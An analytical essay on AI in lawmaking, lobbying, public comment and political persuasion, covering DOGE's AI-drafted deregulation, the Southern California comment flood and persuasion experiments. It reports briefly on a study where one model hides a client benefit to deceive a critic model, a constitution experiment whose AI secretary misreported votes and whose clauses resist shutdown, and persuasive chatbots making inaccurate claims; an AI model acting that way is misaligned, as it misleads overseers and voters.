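At the Transportation Department's demonstration in December 2025, the presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords into Gemini, and got something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. But one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part with legal force. Better instructions could probably fix that. The presenter's attitude toward invented content, which in a language model's output can be worded as confidently as the truth, is a more serious problem. Three people present said he showed little concern about it and expected staff to catch it.

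Such errors can lead American courts to strike down a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges have developed this into a duty of reasoned decision-making. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to its choice. It fails if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In the leading case, from 1983, the Transportation Department itself lost after repealing a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone. The duty therefore covers repeals as well as new rules, and agencies carrying out DOGE's plan would have had to meet it many thousands of times.

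Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the output, as agencies already do for mathematical models. They also think the law probably requires officials to do some of the deliberating. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a human to review each proposed repeal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

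Ascher and Lewis both work for Governing for Impact, a group critical of the administration, but others besides the administration's opponents give the same warning. Philip Wallach of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute told Stokel-Walker that judges can strike down a rule if officials skip required procedures. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO trade union federation, expects heavy use of AI in deregulation to bring more judicial scrutiny instead of more repeals.

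I think the legal objection is strong when officials rubber-stamp AI drafts but fairly weak when they use AI for ordinary assistance. Judges have always been reluctant to probe officials' thinking, so they mostly examine the procedure and the written reasons. If officials read an AI draft, correct it and can defend every step, it is hard to see why AI's role should make the rule unlawful. Ascher and Lewis concede that the rubber-stamping they describe may be unrealistic. They cite DOGE's former general counsel, who says that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI.

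An agency's capacity to check drafts then limits how many rules it can issue. At 20 minutes each, Gemini could produce 120 drafts in a 40-hour week. If a lawyer needs a week to check one draft properly, a team of ten can approve only ten of them that week, and the other 110 either wait or are issued unchecked. The Transportation Department has become less able to do this checking because it lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than a hundred lawyers, in about a year.

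No court is known to have ruled on a regulation that an agency drafted with AI. The closest decision, from May 2026, concerns grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT flagged one grant as related to DEI because its project concerned a massacre that had affected black civil rights.

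A federal court found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. The court rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The ruling suggests that officials can't blame the software for reasons they have adopted, and that a record of their prompts can become evidence against them. It does not decide whether an agency may draft a regulation with AI, since it rests on the Constitution and not on the duty of reasoned decision-making.

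The threat of losing in court may still deter a hurried agency less than its critics hope. In the air tour example, meeting the 30-day target saves about 18 months. Suppose losing a lawsuit takes two years and making the rule again takes another 43 months, for a total of 67 months. The agency still saves time on average if rushing raises its chance of losing by less than about 27 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm a bad transport rule could do in the meantime, which an official who wants to issue many rules quickly may also disregard.

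Losing in court could also do less damage to an agency's plans. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down an agency's rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides they may not, a defective rule might lose its force only for the people who sued, and an agency that hastily issued a hundred rules could preserve most of the effect of each.

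### Can AI agents write law without a model to copy?

Most legal drafting adapts existing law. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) tested how AI agents draft when there is little to adapt, by having them write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. The 40 sessions used six families of models. In each session, one model played every part, including a neutral secretary and five debaters with fixed outlooks, such as a libertarian and a communitarian. Half the sessions added an authoritarian character called the Hegemon. Separately, half took place in a virtual world open to humans and half in one closed to them.

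The debaters first proposed articles independently. They then commented on the pooled proposals without knowing who had written what, and made their final arguments. The secretary drafted a constitution from the comments and arguments, and the debaters voted on each provision. The 40 constitutions contained 627 clauses.

Ricaud and Galushko measured novelty with software that scores how similar two passages are in wording and meaning. They compared every clause with 187 national constitutions and three human rights documents, and separately with five laws and declarations on digital rights and AI. Only one clause, which capped the share of its computing power that an agent could use to copy itself, was extremely different from both groups. Most clauses restated a familiar legal idea in technical terms. For instance, the privacy of the home became a protected memory space. Human lawmakers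 also borrow heavily, so this result is less damaging than it may sound.

The agents were worse at working out the consequences of an idea. Of the 86 clauses about shutting down an agent, 27 required something like due process without naming anyone to judge the case. Many clauses required an agent's consent before someone changed it or restored it to an earlier version, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the agent after the change. The agents mostly treated the power to rewrite their own goals as a form of learning, so they wrote no rules for the problems that distinguish it from learning.

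The procedure also had faults. The digital-rights expert always spoke first and supplied 36 percent of the traceable clauses, compared with about 15 percent from each of the other four debaters. The secretary misreported some votes. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon, who was supposed to oppose the others, voted for everything.

Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such agents can assist lawmakers but cannot replace them. Their evidence that this limit will last is weaker. They acknowledge that the secretary had to fit each constitution into two to four short articles, which left little room for courts and appeals. None of the six models was among the most capable of April 2026, when the sessions took place. The agents also wrote their most varied and competent clauses on subjects close to existing constitutional law, such as audits and privacy. Ordinary bills on pensions or parking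 have far more precedent than a constitution for software, so the experiment probably understates how useful the models would be for drafting them.

### Less dependence on lobbyists?

Legislators without staff may gain more from AI drafting than governments that already employ lawyers. Priestley says that members in Vermont and many other states have no offices or paid staff. A lobbyist who arrives with a finished amendment offers them something they could not easily produce themselves. Schneier and Sanders observe that lawmakers have begun to use AI for drafting help that used to come from staff, interns or lobbyists. If a member can get a competent draft in an evening and ask a model what the lobbyist's version would change, the lobbyist's text becomes less valuable.

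This would weaken one source of lobbyists' influence but not others. Lobbyists also know which legislators will support a bill, their clients may pay for campaigns, and they can use the same software themselves. Priestley reports that some policy staff worry lobbyists will hand AI-written amendments to a committee chair, bypassing the legislature's lawyers, although she knows of no case yet. Schneier and Sanders fear that AI will make it practical to write laws with thousands of special cases, which would give powerful interests more places to hide favours (microlegislation).

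A legislator who stops relying on lobbyists for draft text may start relying on an AI company, which has its own interest in how AI is regulated. Priestley has wondered whether a model would play down the dangers of AI when asked about harms to children, businesses or society. To her surprise, it gave her evidence that such systems are risky. This is reassuring, but only about direct questions from someone watching for bias. Bias would be much harder to notice in the way a model defines a term such as "developer" in a draft bill.

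## Lobbying and public comments produced with AI

Before a lobbyist hands a committee chair a finished amendment, somebody has to notice the bill, work out how it would affect the client, write wording that suits the client better and find an official willing to propose it. If the bill is prominent, the client may also want members of the public to write in.

Monitoring, assessing and drafting are almost entirely work time. Finding a receptive official is only partly work time, because software can search voting records for likely allies, but the official still has to take the meeting and agree. Mobilising supporters also takes labour, but it is meant to change what officials will agree to, so it is partly agreement time.

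### Finding the bills that matter to a client

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) reports an early test of using a language model to assess bills for a company. Nay gave the model the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with the company's description of its business from its annual report. The model had to generate an answer on whether the bill might affect the company, with an explanation and a confidence rating.

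OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, correctly judged whether a bill would affect a company in 75.1 percent of 485 pairs of bill and company. Always answering "no" would have been right for 70.9 percent, or about twenty fewer pairs, because most bills don't affect a given company. The model before it was right for only 52.2 percent. Nay calls the newer model's confidence ratings relatively well calibrated, which seems generous because it gave a rating above 90 to 433 of its 485 answers, and only 79 percent of those were right. A lobbyist could not have used the ratings to decide which answers to check.

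The same model then wrote letters to the sponsors of relevant bills. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, praised a plan for the government to negotiate drug prices, which a drug company would be unlikely to support. Nay then told the model that the company wanted profits and few restrictions, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. In the next version, the company asked the government to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when setting prices. The experiment did not measure whether either letter would persuade anyone.

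Models have improved so much since then that these scores are out of date. Newer studies mostly test related tasks. *LegiGPT* (2025) uses GPT-4 to monitor bills on a single subject, transport. It searches for keywords, then has the model check whether the sentences containing them are about transport, and then whether the whole bill is. This removes bills that use a transport word only in passing or as a metaphor.

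*Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) introduced a larger dataset than Nay's, with 936 bills and 4,439 bill-company pairs. One model plays a lobbyist who proposes an amendment with a hidden benefit for a company, and tries to deceive a second model that plays a critic. Researchers can't use the dataset to test whether newer models are better at Nay's task, because that would require human judgements of which companies are relevant to each bill. Software chose the companies in this dataset by comparing their business summaries with the text of the bills.

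Cheap monitoring probably matters most to organisations that now do little or none. A large company already pays people to watch Congress, so it would learn of a bill only a little sooner. A tenants' group with two employees could go from following one legislature badly to following several. Nay makes a similar point about nonprofits and individual citizens, but adds that campaign donations arguably have more influence than any of the writing tasks he tested.

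### Amendments that few people notice

In 2013 a Massachusetts bill proposed to restrict the commercial use of data collected from schoolchildren online. Education advocates who cared about privacy liked it, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms, according to Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*.

Microlegislation usually works on a smaller scale than this, through a phrase or clause that serves a narrow interest without attracting attention. Amy McKay, the political scientist who coined the term, studied it in the US Senate Finance Committee's work on the health reform known as Obamacare. She used plagiarism-detection software to find wording shared between the written requests of 866 lobbying groups and 564 amendments that senators offered in committee. She then matched the results with records of campaign contributions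 and fundraising events.

A contribution raised a group's predicted chance of getting an amendment it wanted from 7 to 26 percent, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. The link between money and results was stronger at the amendment stage than in votes and floor debates, which the public can follow more easily, and stronger when legislators had no strong preference. McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, argues that contributions help most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention.

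These are correlations, and some groups may have given money to senators who already agreed with them. Getting a senator to offer an amendment is also much easier than getting that amendment into law. Most of the innocuous-looking phrases that McKay traced never made it into the bill. Butler and Miller (2022) observe in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies connect lobbying with the final fate of bills.

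Still, microlegislation can bypass the veto players in Tsebelis's theory. A senator who doesn't notice what a clause does, or doesn't care, won't block it. The clause then becomes law with the rest of the bill, and its sponsor needs to persuade only one person.

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that AI could produce such clauses in bulk. A language model would write small changes to a bill and predict whether a human reader would notice their effect. An economic model would estimate how much each change was worth to the client. A third system would work out which legislators to approach, and how. A well-paid team now takes days or weeks to write and compare a few alternatives, but software could generate millions and keep the most profitable.

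The third system is the most speculative. In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, Sanders and Schneier (2021) propose representing legislators, lobbyists and voters as points in a network, with lines between those who communicate. A model trained on past votes could then guess a legislator's unstated view from the views of the people connected to her, or pick the state where a proposal has the best chance. Sanders and Schneier describe possible inputs and predictions, and acknowledge that they are speculating about how well any of it would work.

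Even a perfect version would leave access and money to humans, as Sanders and Schneier accept. Suppose, purely for illustration, that McKay's percentages applied to every request a group made. A group that donates would get 26 amendments from 100 requests, and one that doesn't would need about 370 requests to get as many. AI makes it easy to write 370 requests, but a senator's staff would probably give the last one less attention than the first. Groups that donate could also use the same software.

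The argument is stronger when applied to many legislatures at once. Within one committee, the same few people have to consider every extra amendment, but fifty state legislatures have different members. Sanders and Schneier note that a seat in a state or local body may cost only tens of thousands of dollars to win, so one donor can matter a great deal. Most interest groups have presumably not worked in all of these places because of the labour of following each one and adapting the text to its law, and AI could do most of that.

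### The vote on gas appliances in Southern California

The best-known case of a suspected AI comment campaign concerns air pollution around Los Angeles. The South Coast Air Quality Management District had spent nearly two years on rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and would have set a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The district expected them to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. On 6 June 2025 its board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

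Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract only a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of SoCalGas, the region's gas utility, and he did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

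One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about one. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten.

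Five replies are too few to establish how many messages were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing about their message could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample probably wasn't random, because people surprised to hear of a message sent in their name have more reason to reply. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

The role of AI is also in doubt. Despite its title, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the newspaper's original story, says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. After the story appeared, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using the tool. He declined to explain how CiviClick had produced the comments, citing confidentiality agreements.

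CiviClick advertises an AI message generator that automatically varies the wording, according to Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. This shows that the company could have used AI, but not that it did. The district never concluded that AI wrote the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. A template and a mailing list might have been enough to produce them. Clevinger said that CiviClick contacted over half a million people, so a response from only about 4 percent of them would produce 20,000 messages.

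People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but that claim appeared in a sponsored article, and consultants have an interest in taking credit for a victory.

Board members gave other reasons at the time. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that they were worried about costs to property owners and manufacturers, and about whether the electricity grid could handle the extra demand. A coalition that included SoCalGas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, for and against. On the day of the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on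 gas in new buildings in 2023.

At least two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for a majority in favour, since one switch would only have tied the vote. Nobody has shown that the emails changed two votes, but they could have, because members who were unsure about the cost may have taken 20,000 messages as a sign that voters were angry about it. The board also voted 7–4 to consider weaker rules, which suggests that some members objected more to the plan's details than to its purpose.

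In March 2026, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes the comments as AI-generated without qualification, but the group supported the defeated rules. Investigators with the power to demand CiviClick's records could determine who sent the messages and whether AI wrote them, but it would be much harder to establish why seven board members voted as they did.

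### Whether faster reading cancels faster writing

Officials can also use AI to read public comments. In 2025 the British government used its AI tool Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government thinks Consult could eventually save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth £20 million in staff costs.

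The government also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it had two chances to find a match whenever the groups disagreed. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses a theme or adds one wrongly. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, compared with 0.74 between the two groups. By this measure, Consult was about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, or slightly more, although the government was evaluating its own software.

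The task was easier than the number of responses suggests. The Independent Water Commission (2025) records that 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns run by three environmental or civic groups and a petition site. One campaign used a single template for all 970 of its responses. The commission dealt with that campaign and one other separately because they did not follow its questions. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations, which probably contained most of the technical evidence. The invitation to respond also stayed open for eight weeks, and no reading tool could shorten that period.

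Consult, which sorts messages by theme, can help officials find the arguments in a flood of repetitive comments. If 20,000 messages repeat the same complaint about the cost of furnaces, software can identify that argument in minutes. An elected board, however, may care more about how many people are complaining. Sorting gives the board a faster count of opponents but doesn't verify who sent each message, so the count may include people who don't know that a comment was submitted in their name.

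AI may also undermine the rough filters that readers now use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments to US agencies about AI, discarded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier work had found that such comments seldom contain much substance. The cutoff was reasonable, since more than 2,000 of these were form letters averaging 184 words. But length is a useful sign of effort only while two pages take more effort to write than one paragraph, and a campaign that knows about the filter can ask a model for three pages.

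Varied and detailed comments create the most work, because an American agency has to address important objections for its rule to survive in court. Suppose an agency usually receives 50 distinct objections and takes a day to answer each. If critics use AI to submit 500, and AI also lets the agency answer ten times faster, it still needs 50 days. But if a lawyer has to spend half a day checking each answer, the checking alone takes 250 days.

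Some offices have responded by restricting submissions. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the Irish body that hears appeals over access to environmental information stopped taking them by email in April. Appeals must now arrive by post or through a web form that limits their length. One official had warned that AI-written appeals could be so long that staff might miss or misread the complaint. Another doubted that the form would help, since people could paste AI text into it.

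The €50 fee for each Irish appeal may be a better defence against mass submissions, although it wasn't designed as one. Filing twenty thousand appeals would cost a million euros, however easy they were to write. Public comments on regulations are normally free, and charging for them would keep out poor people with something useful to say. Identity checks would deter fewer of these people, but an agency could only use them to confirm that each sender exists.

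### Blocking and enacting

Stopping a change usually takes less work than making one. Suppose a bill needs the consent of three bodies, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, so the bill has about a 51 percent chance of passing. An opponent who wins over one body completely reduces that chance to zero, while a supporter who does the same raises it only to 64 percent, because the other two can still refuse.

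Small amounts of persuasion help supporters and opponents about equally. Lowering one body's chance of agreeing from 80 to 70 percent cuts the bill's chance of passing by about 6 points, and raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds about 6. So AI that makes everyone's lobbying slightly better should not favour opponents much, but AI that makes it possible to overwhelm a single decision-maker should.

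Delay also helps people who prefer the current rule, whereas supporters of a new rule gain nothing by giving the agency more work. The Southern California board sent the proposals back to a committee and by the following spring had not announced when it would reconsider them. An opponent who adds 200 days of work to a rulemaking keeps the old rule in force 200 days longer, even if all their objections fail.

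Most of the reported cases fit this pattern. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments opposing air-quality rules that were submitted in their names through a different firm that also advertises AI. Officials in Ohio and elsewhere have received seemingly fake comments intended to block renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). In Britain, a service uses AI to help people object to planning applications, as Stokel-Walker notes. But in North Carolina, where CiviClick also worked, mass emails supported a new gas pipeline. Two county commissioners there replied to apparent constituents and found that those people had not written to them. The list may also be skewed, because the losing side has the most reason to investigate the comments, and environmental groups have made the complaints in most of these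 cases.

With microlegislation, the opponent has the harder job, because a clause hidden in a bill that has to pass, such as a budget, gets through unless somebody objects. The opponent has to find the clause among hundreds of pages and work out whom it benefits before the vote. AI that reads amendments could help opponents more than AI that writes them helps lobbyists, but only if the text is public early enough to act on. If a committee receives an amendment an hour before it votes, an opponent with good software may find the hidden benefit but have no time to persuade anyone to remove it.

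Firms like CiviClick sell their services to whoever pays, and neither mass emails nor small amendments seem to need the most capable model. A six-month lead in AI would therefore be less useful here than a long contact list or a large donation budget, and AI companies can have those too. A lead would matter more if the best model could find profitable clauses that rival models could not detect. The 2024 experiment with a lobbyist and a critic is an early version of that contest. The result when the lobbyist has the stronger model could matter more than how many letters either side can write.

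## Political persuasion by AI systems

Changing who governs or passing a law by referendum requires persuading thousands or millions of voters, while a lobbyist may need to win over only one senator. Campaigns could already send messages to that many people, but arguing with them individually used to take a human for each conversation.

### How a conversation persuades

The writer of a bulk message has to guess what matters to the reader. In a conversation with a chatbot, a voter who objects that a new tax would hurt small shops can get an answer to that objection within seconds, with figures, and then raise another. Human canvassers can also answer objections, but a campaign can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once.

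Bulk messages written by AI change some people's minds. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews early trials in which messages written by the language model GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 percent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor letting people interact with the model was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

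A much larger set of experiments did find an advantage for conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models. A control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52 percent further.

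The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. When told to focus on facts and evidence, they moved participants' opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to participants' moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Giving the models personal information about participants added only 0.4 points on average, so a campaign with detailed files on voters may gain less from them than people often fear.

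### Training, size and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial training stage, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. That is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

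The researchers also tried training specifically for persuasion. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the leading companies' own models, the average gain was only about 0.6 points.

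Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, so the small model depended on a large company's system to choose its replies. A group without such access would need another capable model and tens of thousands of recorded conversations.

Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate, but the figure for the newer GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions stressed facts and evidence. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a Llama model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts. Perhaps the models run short of good evidence when they produce so many claims.

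### Conversations about real candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy they seldom consider. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*). The American experiment had roughly 2,300 participants, according to Particle News.

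Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

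The American participants' voting intentions changed less than their opinions. After the conversation, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points in the pro-Harris group, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group. Facts also affected voting intentions in Canada, where the chatbot for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share of stated votes by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when it had to avoid them.

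### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expert debaters and professional canvassers were more persuasive than AI systems. It used 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, none of whom were told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

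| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion-level debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are measured relative to a chat about a non-political subject. During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

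The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. Without those limits, the AI had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The experiment may exaggerate the AI's lead over a well-equipped campaign worker, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. Real campaign staff can do both. The experiment also provides little evidence about doorstep conversations, because a persuader speaking in person cannot deliver 294 words in a second.

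The low cost of chatbots may matter more than their skill at persuasion. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages. A chatbot writes perhaps 1,800 words in that time, probably for a few pence. Even if chatbots were no better than canvassers, a campaign using them could afford far more conversations, provided enough voters agreed to take part.

The effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI increased donations to Save the Children over a neutral chat by more than three times as much as canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

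### From a changed opinion to a vote

To affect an election, a campaign has to get voters' attention, change their minds or strengthen their existing support, and make sure they vote. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The persuasion approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach, for example, was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly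 from people who already did.

A campaign may therefore need one approach for opponents and another for supporters who might stay at home. Signing an online petition is also much easier than voting. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, an AI that favoured a participant's own candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, although most participants had already said they were certain to vote. People often overstate how likely they are to vote. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* measured actual turnout among people who had received volunteers' letters, and found that the more effective kind of letter raised it by 0.6 points.

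In the British experiments, about 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month, and the later follow-up found that about 15 percent remained after five to ten months. Because elections take place on fixed dates, a campaign gains little from persuading someone a year early. It would do best to hold its conversations in the last few weeks before the vote, or to repeat them.

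Short-lived persuasion can have lasting institutional effects if people vote before it fades. A senator who wins because of a temporary shift in opinion keeps the seat for six years, and laws that the senator helps to pass may last much longer.

### Ballot measures and ordinary elections

In an ordinary election, people vote for a candidate with positions on many subjects. To pass any particular law, the winner still needs a majority in the legislature, and often the consent of a second chamber and an executive. By then, much of the public enthusiasm that a chatbot created may have faded. A ballot measure is more direct because voters approve the text of the law themselves, and the people who could block a bill in the legislature usually have no say.

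Opinions on ballot measures may also be easier to change. In a smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise some psychedelics, chatbots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, several times as far as they moved American opinions about Harris and Trump. Most people had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about the presidency, and the proposal had no party label to guide them. Voters with a long ballot also have good reason to ask a chatbot for help. California's ballot had 14 propositions in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026).

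Suppose a campaign needs to raise its share of the vote by one point. If each conversation raises the chance of a favourable vote by 2 points, as in the American candidate experiment, the campaign must talk to half of all voters. If each raises it by 10 points, one voter in ten is enough. The 10-point figure is optimistic for a ballot measure, because a change in opinion may not produce an equal change in votes.

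Ballot measures take time because organisers usually have to collect signatures months ahead, often by hand, and then wait for the election. AI could help them find people and persuade them to sign, but it cannot bring the election forward. If the measure passes, though, the law may last. In California, for example, the legislature generally cannot repeal a law that voters initiated without their approval.

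### Campaign chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Real campaigns have found it hard to get voters to talk to AI. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 (about 1 percent) replied.

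Taylor won easily. Even if every reply had led to a full conversation, and each conversation had raised the chance of a vote for Taylor by 10 percentage points, the assistant would have gained her about 1,000 votes. The published account doesn't compare the people who received texts with similar voters who did not, so the effect is unknown. People who reply to a political text may also be more interested or better informed than those who ignore it.

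Human volunteers had reached more people in the previous year's race for the same court. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reports 25,605 individual conversations, by phone and in person, in support of Susan Crawford. According to the memo, Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, spent over $25 million supporting her opponent. Crawford won, and Split Ticket (2025), an election analysis site, concluded that liberal voters' higher turnout gave her an advantage that no realistic amount of campaigning by Musk could have erased.

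Reply rates were similar in the 2026 midterms. Vector Political, a texting firm, had sent 2.5 million messages by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The firm says that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, which is possible if it texted many of them several times. A competitor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026. The service may not be cheap. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company that offers AI text conversations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*.

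Participants in the experiments were paid to take part, but a campaign can't make voters answer its messages, even if it can text every voter in a state in an afternoon. A cheaper or more capable chatbot would not solve this problem.

If both sides use similar chatbots, much of the persuasion could also cancel out. The experiments do not show how much, because each participant heard from only one side. A campaign could also try to discredit its opponent's chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics. People who saw the model as politically biased were harder to persuade. Studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes people harder to persuade.

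### Chatbots that voters consult themselves

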